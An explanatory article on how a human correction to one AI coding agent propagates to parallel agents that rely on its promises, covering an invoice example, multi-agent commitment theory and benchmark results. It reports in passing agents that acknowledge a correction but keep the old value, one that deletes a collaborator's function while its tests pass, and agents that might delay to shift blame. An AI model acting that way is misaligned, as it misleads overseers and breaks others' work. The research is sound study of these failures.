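# Human corrections to one AI agent when parallel agents already depend on its commitments

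## What goes wrong when one agent in a working team is corrected?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions. With a coding agent, a person describes a change to a program, and the agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an introduction to its coding agent, describes a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result, which can run to dozens of actions. The model alone can only write text, so software around it, called the *harness*, runs its tool calls (single actions, such as reading a file or running a command), carries its messages and stores its state. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

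An agent knows only what is in its context window about its task. This window is the text the model receives at each step, including instructions, files it has read, and the output of its commands. The agent has to look for any other information. Most of the problems described below come from this limit.

One person can run several agents on the same project at once. Usually an agent or program called a *coordinator* divides the job among them and combines their results. Each agent has its own context window and often its own copy of the files, and a version-control program such as Git merges the copies later. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives a default limit of twenty subagents running at once in one Claude Code session. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives a default of six open threads for Codex, its coding agent.

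Agents that work at the same time have to rely on things that don't exist yet. If one agent is still writing the customer database, another can start on the customer page only by trusting what the first has told it about the database. A *commitment* is what one agent has told another it will deliver, in a form the other can build on. Sometimes the team records the agreed names, inputs, outputs and behaviour in an *interface contract*, but often there is only a message. A *dependent* is an agent whose finished or running work relies on a commitment. The *principal* is the person or organisation whose instructions the agents are meant to follow. A *correction* is an instruction from a human that arrives during a task and adds to, changes or withdraws an earlier one.

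### Four agents and one invoice

Suppose a small firm wants automatic billing and a new login page, and a coordinator divides the work among four agents. Agent A supplies the invoice data, including a field (a named slot in a record) called "amount", which is in dollars. Agent B adds up the amounts on each invoice. Agent C emails the total to the customer. Agent D builds the login page.

Early on, A tells B that "amount" will hold the price in dollars, such as 19.99. This is a commitment, and it makes B a dependent of A. C is also a dependent, though indirectly, because it sends out what B computes. D doesn't depend on any of this.

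Then the human tells A, in A's session, to store money as whole cents. This is sensible, because computers usually hold decimal fractions such as 19.99 only approximately, and the small errors can pile up when a program adds many of them. A lot of billing software counts in whole cents for this reason. A carries out the instruction properly, changing the invoice amount from 19.99 to 1999 and updating its own tests, which pass.

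B's code still reads "amount" and treats it as dollars. B's tests also pass, because B wrote them with 19.99 as the sample value. Git merges the two pieces without a conflict because A and B worked in different files, and Git reports a conflict only where two copies change the same or neighbouring lines. C then emails a bill for $1,999.00 to a customer who owes $19.99.

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested a similar fault, in which the producing agent also renames the field. Keeping the old name is, if anything, worse. A program that looks for a missing field will often crash or show a blank, which somebody notices, but one that finds 1999 where it used to find 19.99 will keep adding without an error.

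No agent clearly did its job badly, since A followed its instruction and B built what A had described. B's work has gone *stale*, meaning that it rests on an instruction, contract or result that someone has since replaced. Nothing in B's files shows this, because the assumption "dollars" came from a message in B's context window and was never recorded in the code. A record of which inputs, decisions and earlier results a piece of work used (its *provenance*) would have let A or the coordinator find B's calculation, but nobody in the example kept one.

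The harm also depends on when the correction arrives. An agent *publishes* a result or effect by making it visible to other agents or to the outside world. This happens three times in the example: A's message about dollars, A's release of the new data, and C's email. If the correction had come before the first, the others would have had nothing to redo. Between the first and the second, B has to rewrite some code. After the third, a customer has a wrong bill, which changing the code can't undo.

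### Additions, revisions and retractions

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts corrections into three kinds. In an addition, the user starts with an incomplete request and later supplies more details or requirements. In a revision, the user changes something that was wrong. In a retraction, the user withdraws details or constraints given earlier. The paper defines these kinds for a single agent working on websites, and the interruptions in its tests never invalidate progress the agent has already made. When other agents depend on the corrected agent's commitments, a correction can invalidate progress already made.

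A correction can be an addition, as when the human tells A to supply a currency code next to each amount. A puts the code in a new field and leaves the old one unchanged, so A's commitment still holds and B's totals remain correct. But the commitment may no longer be enough, because B's code doesn't read the new field. The first invoice that mixes euros and dollars will get a total that adds the two as if they were the same currency.

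The instruction to store cents is a revision. It makes A's commitment false but changes nothing that B can see, because the field has the same name and still holds a number. B has to change, but it can't find that out from its own work.

A retraction gives A less to do, but it can break the work of agents that depend on A. Suppose the human says that A no longer needs to supply "amount" because the payment company will provide it. B's code then looks for a field that isn't there and probably stops with an error, which is noticeable. Withdrawing a constraint can cause errors that are harder to notice. If A originally had to make sure that no amount was ever blank, and the human drops that requirement so that staff can save drafts, B's code may count a blank as zero and C may send somebody an invoice for zero.

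A correction that only adds to A's task can still change what A promised B. Suppose a human tells A to "also include sales tax in the amount." If B's code already adds tax, the customer pays it twice. An agent can't tell from a correction's wording how it will affect its peers, so it has to compare the correction with its commitments to them.

### Who sees a message typed during a run

None of this would matter much if every agent saw every correction. In current products they don't.

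Claude Code lets a person type while the agent is working. As of November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the message is queued until the running tool calls finish, and the model then receives it while it is still working on the current prompt. If A has just started a ten-minute test run, the correction can go unread for ten minutes. Pressing Escape interrupts the agent's work instead. Another key combination delivers the message without that wait by moving running commands and helper agents into the background where possible. They keep running there, and the helpers still follow their earlier instructions.

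Codex offers a similar choice. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, as of May 2026, pressing Enter during a run adds the new instruction to the current turn, while pressing Tab holds it for the next one. *Codex CLI v0.149.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a newer command that sends a message to a different session. If that session is busy, it finishes its turn before it gets to the message.

In Claude Code, a main agent can launch helpers called subagents, which normally start with a fresh context window. They see only a task description that the main agent writes, not its conversation with the person, so a correction typed to the main agent reaches a subagent only if the main agent passes it on. Anthropic says the subagent then treats the message as normal task direction, even if it changes the course of the work. The person can also open one subagent's transcript and type there, but only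 that subagent gets the message. In Codex, the user can switch between agent threads or ask Codex to steer or stop a running subagent. OpenAI doesn't describe any automatic notice to the other agents.

The arrangement closest to the invoice example is the agent team, an experimental feature of Claude Code that is off by default. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a coordinating lead session, teammates with separate context windows, a shared task list, and a mailbox for each agent. The human can write to any teammate without going through the lead. If the human writes to A this way, the line about cents appears only in A's context window, and B, C, D and the lead do not see it. The lead gets A's final answer when A stops, but gets the correction only if A mentions it. A can write to teammates by name but cannot address the whole team at once, so it has to send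 a separate message to each recipient.

The shared task list can hold back B's task until A's is complete, then release it automatically. This keeps the work in order, but the link between the two tasks contains no information about units of money.

A person may also run A and B as two separate sessions outside a team. Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging* describes a nearly identical case, in which a change in one session breaks what another is building on. Claude can then send the other session a warning, either unprompted or at the user's request. The message contains only text written by the sending agent, without the conversation history or any files, so B would get A's account of the correction and not the human's own words. B reads it between tool calls. The message may never arrive, because Claude Code may hold it for the human's approval, depending on the two sessions' permission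 settings, and by default drops a held message after five minutes if nobody answers. Even if the message is delivered, it never counts as the user's consent, because it comes from another agent.

In the example, these channels all work only if the human, the lead or A notices that B needs to hear about the cents.

### What the corrected agent can do

If A does notice, it can tell its peers that "amount" will hold cents from now on and leave them to adapt. It can pause them, or ask the coordinator to, so that C sends nothing until B has adapted. It can undo work, although Anthropic notes that Claude Code can restore edited files but not undo actions on remote systems. Once an email has gone out, A can only use *compensation*, an action that makes up for an effect nobody can exactly undo, such as sending a second email with an apology and the right total. It can ask or object by replying to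 the human that B computes totals from dollars and that somebody has to change B as well. Or it can refuse the correction and keep supplying dollars.

The human's instruction doesn't fully settle what A should do. A may be right to store cents, because the human outranks the other agents and the newest instruction replaces the older one, but A did exactly that in the version where the customer got a bill for $1,999.00.

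Under the rule that the newest instruction wins, A should store money in cents instead of dollars. The rule doesn't settle how A should handle the effect on B, because the human gave A no instruction about B. A can switch to cents without telling B, or warn B first and switch once B has answered. It can also store cents internally and convert them to dollars wherever B reads the field until B's code is ready, or finish the new version and delay its release. All four options obey the correction, but only the first leads straight to the wrong bill.

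Always protecting the peers doesn't work either. A cannot see into B's context window, and the human may already have told B to expect cents. If A then keeps converting its amounts back to dollars as a precaution, B's code reads 19.99 as a number of cents, and the customer gets a bill for about twenty cents. This is the same mismatch in reverse, caused by A's attempt to protect B. Pausing the whole team until someone has worked out what each agent expects would prevent both bills, but it would also stop D, whose login page has no amounts in it.

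## What does an agent owe to peers who have built on its promise?

The bill can come out wrong if A always obeys the human or if it always protects its peers, so it matters exactly what A committed to when it told B to expect dollars. Computer scientists began working on this question in about 1990 because they were designing teams of programs that had to plan around one another's plans. They weren't considering a human who gives one program a new instruction, and some of their theories fit that case better than others.

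### Why A may not simply go quiet

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) starts with two drivers in a convoy. One leads, and the other follows until the route home is familiar. Suppose each driver intends to do their part for as long as the other does. If the leader realises that they don't know where the follower lives, they have no reason to go on leading, and nothing in the arrangement stops them from speeding away. Worse, the arrangement can collapse even when neither driver has given up. The follower might see the leader take an odd turn, wrongly conclude that the leader can no longer guide them, and make other plans.

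Their remedy is a definition of joint commitment, which they call a *joint persistent goal*. It relies on mutual belief: each agent believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. Two agents have a joint persistent goal to bring about some result, for some reason, if three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that the result has not come about yet.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want it to come about.
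3. Until they mutually believe that the result has come about, that it never will, or that the reason has gone, they go on mutually believing that each has the result at least as a *weak goal*.

An agent with a weak goal may still want the result. Otherwise, it believes that the result has come about or is impossible, and it wants this to become a mutual belief.

The duty to speak up follows from these definitions. Say the leader discovers privately that it can't get the follower home. In this logic an agent can't want what it believes to be impossible, so the leader drops the goal at once, and with it the joint persistent goal ends. But the third condition, which held when the two set out, covers the whole period until they mutually believe that the trip is off, and the follower knows nothing yet. The leader must therefore still have a weak goal. It no longer wants the result and doesn't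 think the result has come about, so only one state is left: it wants both of them to believe that the trip is impossible. It keeps this new goal until they do, and the usual way to get there is to signal. (The proof assumes that the leader doesn't change its mind and that the two can always reach mutual belief.)

The follower has a matching duty to keep following. Levesque and colleagues argue that this is reasonable even when the follower has doubts, because it can count on the leader to say if the trip is pointless. In the invoice example, B is right to go on building for dollars as long as it hears nothing, because A's silence works as a confirmation.

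The 1990 definition doesn't fit the correction well. Suppose the result is invoice data in dollars, and the reason for it is that the human wants dollars. When the human asks for cents, the reason has gone, but the result has neither come about nor become impossible, since A could still supply dollars. The weak goal doesn't cover the case where only A has learned that the reason has gone. Under a strict reading, A must keep aiming at dollars until B also knows that the human has changed the instruction. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) filled this gap by allowing an agent that learns the reason has gone to drop the goal, but requiring it to make this known to the whole team.

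Both versions are awkward for A. Under the later one, A may switch to cents before telling B, and until B is told, it adds up cents as if they were dollars. The earlier one prevents this, but A disobeys the human until it reaches B. In both versions, the human is the reason for the joint goal but not a party to it. A's duty to B is therefore the same whether the human has given an order or A has noticed that it misread the original request.

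### Whom to tell, and how often to think again

If "the whole team" includes D, A has to interrupt D's work on the login page with news about money. *Commitments and conventions* (Jennings, 1993) proposed a more selective scheme. Jennings objected that Cohen and Levesque had built one fixed set of rules for dropping a commitment into the definition of commitment, and he separated the rules from the definition. In his scheme, a commitment is a pledge to do something, and a *convention* is a rule for when an agent should reconsider the pledge and what it should do about the other agents.

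One of the sample conventions is for teams that can send only a limited number of messages. An agent reconsiders a commitment when it has fulfilled it, when it can't fulfil it, or when the motivation for it has gone. If it drops the commitment for either of the last two reasons, it informs every agent whose goal can't succeed without that commitment. It informs agents for whom the commitment was merely helpful only if the communication channels have spare capacity.

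B depends strongly on A, because it can't compute a correct total if it has the wrong unit for a number. D gets no message. C is harder to classify, because it relies on B's totals but has no commitment from A. It gets a message only if B reconsiders its own promise and then follows the convention itself.

Whether the convention applies depends on how A recorded its promise. If the record reads "supply the field 'amount'", A is still keeping its promise after the change and has nothing to reconsider. If it reads "supply 'amount' in dollars", the correction removes the motivation for the promise, and A has to tell B. Jennings also describes a planning system in which agents reported only the changes they judged significant, because reporting every small one could set off a chain reaction of replanning. That is sensible, but the change from dollars to cents may be a one-line edit in A's files,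 so A could judge it too minor to report even though it matters to B.

A fuller convention, *joint responsibility*, treats the shared aim and the agreed plan as separate commitments. If the plan stops working but the aim still holds, the agents drop the plan and make a new one together. If the same agents can't do that, they look for a different team. They give up the aim only when no new plan is possible. This suits the invoice example better than anything in the joint-intention papers, because all the agents involved in billing still want correct bills and only the dollar format has to change. On this account, A doesn't have to keep the dollar format forever, but it owes B a part in agreeing on the replacement.

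In Jennings's scheme, authority matters when agents settle on conventions, before any correction is made. When one agent asks another to follow a convention, the answer depends partly on which of them has authority over the other, and a system designer can impose one convention on all of them. So a human could require, before work starts, that every agent warn its strong dependents before it changes a format. The sample conventions contain no rule for weighing a human's later instruction against a promise to a peer.

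Conventions do have a practical advantage over joint intentions. As Jennings points out, agents can't reach mutual belief if messages may get lost or take an unknown time to arrive, and a message between two Claude Code sessions may expire before anyone approves it. A convention can require A to send a notice, wait for an answer and try again, all of which A can do.

Reconsidering also takes time, so an agent that keeps reviewing its plans gets less done. In 1991 Kinny and Georgeff measured this trade-off in a simulated grid world, where a single agent scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared. A "bold" agent carried out its whole plan before making another, while a "cautious" one replanned after every step. In a slowly changing world the bold agent did better, because the cautious one spent its time checking plans that were still good. In a fast-changing world the cautious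 agent could do better if planning took little time, because the bold agent kept heading for holes that had disappeared. Jennings overstates the result by reporting that bold agents won in all cases.

The experiments matter little for A, because the human tells A that something has changed. They matter more for B, which has to decide how often to check whether A's promise still stands. If instructions rarely change, B should mostly keep working. If they change every few minutes, frequent checks are worthwhile as long as each one takes little effort, and reading one line in a shared record takes much less effort than reviewing a whole plan. But nobody in the grid world relied on the agent's plans. A cautious agent that revises its plans at every step may score well on its own and still be a poor partner, because the others never know what to build on. The experiments also had no human who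 could overrule the agent's plan. A bold agent in A's place would finish the dollar version before acting on the correction.

### Who can end the promise

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) defines commitments independently of what the agents believe. A professor who offers a student a research assistantship by letter is committed once the letter is posted, even though the student doesn't know about it yet. Singh writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), meaning that the *debtor* x is committed to the *creditor* y, within a group G, that the condition p will come true. The group supplies the norms and settles disputes. A's promise is C(A, B, the team, "amount is in dollars"), and whether A has kept it depends on the data, regardless of what A or B believes.

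Agents can do six things with a commitment, and Singh specifies who may do each.

| Operation | Who performs it | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | A tells B that "amount" will hold dollars |
| Discharge | The debtor, by making the condition true | A supplies the amounts in dollars |
| Cancel | The debtor, within the group's policies | A withdraws the promise after the human asks for cents |
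| Release | The creditor or the group | B tells A that its code now reads cents, so A can stop supplying dollars |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the group | Another agent takes on the job of converting A's cents to dollars for B |
| Assign | The creditor, if it has permission, or the group | B hands the totals to another agent, which can now hold A to dollars |

Delegating the commitment to a converter lets A store cents while B keeps getting dollars. Singh (2019) adds in later lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing*, that the original debtor stays ultimately responsible, so B can still turn to A if the converter fails.

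Cancelling and releasing both end A's duty, but in a cancellation the debtor breaks its commitment, while in a release the creditor or the group lets the debtor off. B knows about the change if B released A, but may not know if A cancelled. An agent that reasons "the requirement has changed, so my promise no longer applies" is granting itself a release, which a debtor can't do under Singh's rules.

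The human's instruction is harder to classify. It went to A, the debtor, so the simplest reading is that the human told A to cancel. But Singh gives the group the ultimate power over commitments among its members, and a group can act through a representative. If the human who runs the team counts as its representative, the human could release A without asking B. Reading "store money as whole cents" as a release would be odd, though, when the human may never have heard of the promise. Even a deliberate release wouldn't fix the bill, because the operation doesn't include telling B.

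A also has two creditors now. It owes the human a value in cents and B a value in dollars, and one field can't hold both. Singh doesn't discuss whether the human's authority settles such a conflict, beyond remarking that a theory may need to model how strong each commitment is.

Singh's *policies*, which are rules about the operations, can supply some of what is missing. In one example, a debtor may cancel one commitment only after another has been cancelled. A team could rule that A may cancel its promise of dollars only after B has cancelled its promise of totals to C. B would then be certain to know about A's cancellation, and C could stop sending invoices before the data changed. But the human's correction would have to wait for B, which may be in the middle of a long test run.

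When A cancels also matters. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes a later version of the theory, in which a commitment has a condition for the creditor to meet, such as "if you build on this field, I will keep it in dollars". Cancelling just terminates the commitment if B hasn't built anything yet, but it is a violation once B has built on the field. This version also lets agents suspend a commitment and reactivate it later, so A could put its promise on hold while the two sort out the format.

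All of this assumes that someone can find out afterwards what happened, which is hard with present agents. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies duties of this kind to the logs of AI agents. In its running example, a purchasing agent hears that someone has revoked the approval for an order and must cancel the order by a deadline. The researchers paired runs under the same task rule, one that fulfilled the duty and one that violated it, then deleted the evidence that an agent had received the relevant information. In 69 of 80 pairs, the remaining records became identical, so no judge could have told from them which run had fulfilled the duty. Restoring the evidence made the two runs distinguishable again in all 69 pairs.

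A shared note that reads "amount is now in cents" is weak evidence that A has done its duty. B may not have read the note, or may have read it and not changed its code. A needs an acknowledgement from B, and better still a test in which B's code turns 1999 into a total of 19.99 dollars.

### A price for backing out

If A and B belonged to different firms, each seeking its own profit, A could compensate B for a broken promise with money. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) studies contracts that let either party withdraw by paying the other a penalty agreed on at the start. A higher penalty makes the commitment firmer.

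A contract could instead list the events that excuse each party, but nobody can foresee all of them, and a party may lie about an event that only it can observe. B can't observe a correction made in A's private session, for example. With a penalty in place, B doesn't have to check A's explanation, because A owes the penalty whatever its reason.

One of their worked cases illustrates this, with A as the seller and B as the buyer. A agrees to supply data to B for 52.5. Before delivery, A may hear from another customer, who will offer anything from 0 to 110 with equal probability, and B may hear from another supplier, who will charge anything from 0 to 100. On average, A could earn 55 elsewhere and B could buy for 50, so no binding fixed-price contract appeals to both. If A can withdraw for a penalty of 20 and B for a penalty of 30, A earns about 61.7 on average and B pays about 45.8, so both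 are better off than without a contract.

A has to declare first whether it is withdrawing. If A stays in, B withdraws whenever the other supplier's price plus the penalty of 30 is less than 52.5. The price must therefore be below 22.5, which has a 22.5 per cent chance of happening.

Suppose another customer offers A 80. If A withdraws, it keeps 80 − 20 = 60, which is more than 52.5. An agent that made only this comparison would withdraw for any offer above 72.5. But if A waits, there is a 22.5 per cent chance that B withdraws, in which case A takes the 80 and also collects B's 30. Otherwise A gets 52.5. Waiting therefore brings in 0.225 × 110 + 0.775 × 52.5, or about 65.4, on average, so A waits. A gains by withdrawing first only if the offer is above about 87.

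When both parties must declare at the same moment whether they are withdrawing, both hold out. In another of their cases, with the same price of 52.5, A's penalty is 30 and B's is 26.25. A withdraws only for offers above 90.24, although any offer above 82.5 would leave it better off than the contract. B withdraws only for prices below 20.50, although any price below 26.25 would leave it better off. A contract can therefore stay in force when both parties would rather leave it, because each hopes that the other will withdraw and pay the penalty.

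If one human owns both agents, A mostly doesn't need to compensate B. Moving 20 from A's account to B's gains the owner nothing, and a human who wants cents doesn't need to buy A out of its promise. Sandholm and Lesser themselves note that cooperative agents can do without compensation. In the contract net protocol, an early scheme for handing out tasks, the agent that had assigned a task could cancel it even after the other agent had done part of the work. In Singh's terms, though, that is a creditor releasing a debtor, whereas here the debtor, A, withdraws and the creditor, B, loses its work.

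The incentive to wait could return even under one owner if the harness scored each agent on its own finished tasks. Two agents might both see that a format had to change, but each wait for the other to reopen the matter and take the blame for the delay. Sandholm and Lesser's model covers agents that pursue their own payoffs, so it gives no estimate of how often this would happen among agents taking instructions from the same person.

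A penalty could still be useful as an estimate of what B loses from the correction, which is more the later the correction arrives. The worked cases keep penalties constant, but Sandholm and Lesser mention that a contract could let them rise with time. If B kept the estimate up to date, A could report it to the human when replying to the correction, and the human could decide whether cents were worth the loss to B.

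The contract also assumes that a party that wants to leave will say so and pay. If A writes 1999 where B expects 19.99 without telling B, B keeps acting as if the deal still holds.

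## How well do present agents handle a change to their own task?

A can only warn B properly if A understands how the correction affects its own work. If A tells B that "amount" now holds cents while some of A's files still produce dollars, B will adapt to a change that A has only partly made. Most experiments on mid-task changes involve a single agent, so they cover only this first step.

### How long an agent keeps working before it reads the message

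*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected real sessions between programmers and coding agents. *REVISE* (Qi, Wu et al., 2026), which describes a system that reruns only the work a change affects, used these sessions to examine what agents do while a new user message waits in the queue.

Of the 5,825 sessions that could be analysed, 657 contained a queued message that might be a revision. In 118 sessions, about 2 per cent of those analysed, the agent did some observable work before it received the message. Half of the agent's responses that finished during such a wait did so within 5.54 seconds of the user sending the message. One in twenty took longer than 56.55 seconds, and the slowest took 853.16 seconds (just over fourteen minutes). In a five-second wait, A could still tell B that amounts are in dollars, but B could hardly build much on it, whereas in fourteen minutes B could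 finish its totals.

Not every queued message is a correction. Qi and colleagues read 30 cases by hand and found 20 real revisions, but they had picked the cases to cover different kinds of event, so the sample doesn't show how common revisions are among queued messages. In six of the 20, part of the agent's work looked unaffected, but nobody can confirm this because the logs don't record everything each step relied on.

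### A new instruction in the middle of a task

Zou and colleagues built InterruptBench to test how agents handle additions, revisions and retractions. They started with 165 tasks that already had success checks, set on copies of five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request to leave out a detail, include a mistake or ask for too much, then wrote the user's follow-up message. The flawed request and the follow-up together mean the same as the original task, so the original check still works. The researchers reviewed every pair by hand to make sure that an agent needed the follow-up to get the right answer.

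The agent first finished the flawed request without interruption. The run was then replayed through the first 60 per cent of its actions, the message was inserted, and the agent continued from there. In a comparison run, the agent never got the message but was still judged against the corrected task. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed when it did get the message.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
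|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.2 | 53.9 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.2 | 41.2 | 38.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.2 | 37.0 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 29.7 | 26.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 | 26.7 | 26.1 | 28.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21.8 | 17.6 | 19.4 |

The figures come from 2025 models and don't isolate the effect of the interruption, because Zou and colleagues never gave the agents the complete, correct request at the start. Some of the failures are therefore on tasks that the agent couldn't have done anyway.

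In the comparison runs without the message, every model completed fewer than 5 per cent of the revised tasks, but between 13 and 30 per cent of the tasks with a retraction. An agent that keeps obeying a withdrawn requirement can still reach the right answer, so a missed retraction may go unnoticed.

An addition hardly changed the number of actions agents took, but most models wrote noticeably more. Opus 4.5 produced about 8 per cent more output tokens (word fragments) and Haiku 4.5 about 44 per cent more. Much of Haiku's extra text came in tasks that it failed whether or not it received the message. Retractions reduced the work, by about eight actions per task for Opus 4.5. Most agents that succeeded did so within about ten actions of the message, and giving the others more time led to few further successes.

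In another version of the test, the user sent up to three messages, each with information the agent needed. Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 21.2 per cent with one message to 41.8 per cent with three. DeepSeek V3.1 stopped improving after the second.

One failed run shows a typical error. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user told it to start from a different place. It acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, then reported the times for the old route. Agent A could likewise acknowledge the switch to cents and then test its code on sample data it had generated earlier in dollars. Baumann and colleagues describe a real session in which an agent kept changing the wrong animation setting, although the user corrected it several times.

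### When somebody changes the files

The human might also skip the message to A and edit A's files directly. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found changes by the user in 59.0 per cent of SWE-chat sessions. It then tested nine models on 200 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. When an agent reached the relevant code, a program changed an average of seven lines there and sent a message in the user's name, up to three times per run. The edits looked plausible but were wrong, and the known correct fix no longer worked when applied on top of them.

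When the simulated user interfered, the share of bugs that the models fixed fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 lost only 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. MiniMax M2.7 had the third-best score when it worked alone and the second-worst with interference. The two strongest models lost more on longer tasks, where Opus 4.8 fell from 56 to 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 from 64 to 56, but there were only 25 of these.

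The interruption itself did little harm. When Tan and colleagues inserted a small harmless edit instead of a wrong one, the average for seven models changed by 0.1 points. Announcing a wrong edit didn't reliably help. Three of four models did slightly worse when a message came with the edit than when the code changed without one.

In 63.3 per cent of the failures examined, the wrong edit was still active at the end. But Opus 4.8 left the edit active in only 17.2 per cent of its failures, and more often replaced it with something else that was also wrong.

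SWE-Touch requires the agent to overrule the user, whereas A should follow the human's correction. An agent that distrusted every outside change might do well on this test, but in the invoice example it would change A's data back to dollars.

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case, in which the change is legitimate and the agent has to work with it. They let an agent work on a programming task, saved its state partway through, and continued from that state twice, once with a change and once without. Their 120 scenarios include edits by users and collaborators, new requirements, revised goals and test results that no longer apply. They also used newer models. All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35 per cent of the unchanged runs and 24.79 per cent of the changed ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 62.01 and 18.33 per cent.

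Part of that drop comes from stricter scoring. After a change, the agent also had to pass checks on how it recovered, such as looking at the current state before its first edit, so a run could fail even if the final code worked.

Some of the failures would still affect a dependent agent. In one run, a collaborator added a function for other parts of the program to call. GPT-5.6 Sol used the function at first, then deleted it while fixing the original bug. All 39 original tests passed. If B's code had called that function, it would have broken, and the agent's own test results would not have shown that B was affected.

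Agents also relied on old evidence. In one group of scenarios, a result described an earlier state of the work, and the agent had to get a current result before accepting the task as complete. No system succeeded in any of these scenarios both with and without the change. When a requirement came to light during the work, which resembles an addition, 13 of the 17 systems scored zero on the same measure, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 16.2 per cent.

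Huang and colleagues examined 24 of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases in detail. In the two that involved corrective feedback, the agent succeeded without the feedback and failed with it. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but they resemble the correction in the invoice example more closely than a wrong edit does.

### Early and late corrections

The later a correction arrives, the more the agent has already written or worked out under the old instruction. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) studied corrections that arrive while a reasoning model is still writing out the many intermediate steps that come before its answer. They interrupted this reasoning at points between 10 and 90 per cent of its full length, inserted an update to the problem and let the model continue.

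Wu and colleagues altered maths and programming problems, then gave the model an update that restored the original version. Accuracy generally fell further the later the update came, by up to 60 per cent. Often the model acknowledged the update but treated it as unreliable. In one problem, a jury could award between 0 and *y* points, and the update changed the minimum to 1. The model identified the contradiction with the earlier text and alternated between the two versions. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt, and it accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the errors after updates that came 30 per cent of the way through.

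After the update, the researchers added a short statement to the prompt, in the model's own voice, that it had verified the update came from the user. This solved the problem on two easier maths sets, but only partly on competition maths and programming. In most cases the model also needed less reasoning in total than if it had started again. The fix relies on the statement being true, because a harness that added it to every incoming message would also make a model more likely to accept a message that didn't come from the user.

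When the user asked only for a faster answer, some models stopped reasoning almost at once, and accuracy on the harder problems fell by up to 30 per cent. The human may not think of "please finish quickly" as a correction, but A could respond by skipping the check that would have caught the wrong bill.

These results come from models that anyone can download and run, because commercial services don't let researchers insert text into a model's hidden reasoning. Wu and colleagues tried an imperfect substitute with GPT-5.4-Mini, which wrote its reasoning as part of its answer, and found that it also showed self-doubt. In Claude Code, A would normally see the correction between steps, not in the middle of its reasoning, but its context window would still be full of earlier work that assumed dollars.

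Experiments disagree on whether agents handle early or late changes better. On InterruptBench, Opus 4.5 completed 47.3 per cent of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57.0 per cent when it came at four fifths, while Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better with the early message. In SWE-Shift, GPT-6 Astra's rate of success both with and without the change was 20 points lower for late changes than for early ones, and Fable 5.1's was 15 points lower, but a few weaker models did slightly better with late changes. The results may differ because InterruptBench's messages mostly add information the agent can use from then on, whereas a change in SWE-Shift can make finished work wrong.

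Huang and colleagues tested whether removing old material from the context window would help five systems handle a change. They first told the agent that something had changed, then also gave it a fresh view of the current state, and finally also deleted the conversation from before the change. Together, the three steps raised the rate of success in both runs by 6.0 to 8.7 percentage points, but only to between 10.9 and 17.5 per cent. Deleting the old conversation produced the largest gain in four of the five systems. Allowing the agent more tokens helped up to about four times the usual limit, but hardly at all beyond that.

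This remedy has a serious drawback for A, because the old conversation also contains A's message telling B to expect dollars. If the harness deletes that conversation without keeping a separate list of commitments, A may handle the cents better but fail to warn B about the change.

### What to redo and what to leave alone

An agent can usually keep some of its work after a correction. A has to change the amounts and its tests, but it can keep the customers' names and addresses. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents judge what to keep, using 200 tasks in which a main agent delegates work to subagents and continues working while they finish. The interruptions all come from the subagents' results, not from a human, so the benchmark doesn't show whether an agent gives the right weight to an instruction from its principal.

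The tasks come from five older benchmarks and cover eight situations, with 25 tasks for each situation. In one situation, an old price offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement, and the agent should ignore the offer. In another, reliable invoice details arrive after the agent has filled in and checked a table, and the agent should correct the table. Other tasks involve a report that arrives twice or a subagent that turns down its job.

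A subagent might finish early in one run and late in the next, which would make the runs hard to compare. A controller program therefore holds each result until the main agent reaches a certain point, such as receiving an earlier result or creating a particular file. It then releases at most one new result at a time. If the wait gets too long, it releases the result anyway. The controller doesn't indicate whether the agent should use the result or what the result affects.

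For each event, the researchers wrote a checklist that the agent can't see. It has four parts for the agent's response: what must change, what valid work must stay, what the agent must avoid and what it must check again. A fifth part describes the required outcome. The process score P is the average of the response parts that apply, each between 0 and 1, and Q is the score for the outcome. The final score is

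100 × (P + Q) / 2.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the new version. The task had no forbidden changes, so P was the average of the other three marks, (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or two thirds. The finished proposal was correct, so Q was 1 and the final score was 83.3. A test of the proposal alone would have missed the lack of a proper check.

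The nine models' average scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. Recovery programs that the researchers wrote for the events scored between 96.4 and 98.8, so high scores on the checklists were possible. The models did worst with duplicate reports, averaging 8.6, and with failed subagents, averaging 12.2. In both situations, much of the right response is to leave valid work alone. The models averaged 29.1 when reliable results arrived late, which is perhaps the situation closest to a correction.

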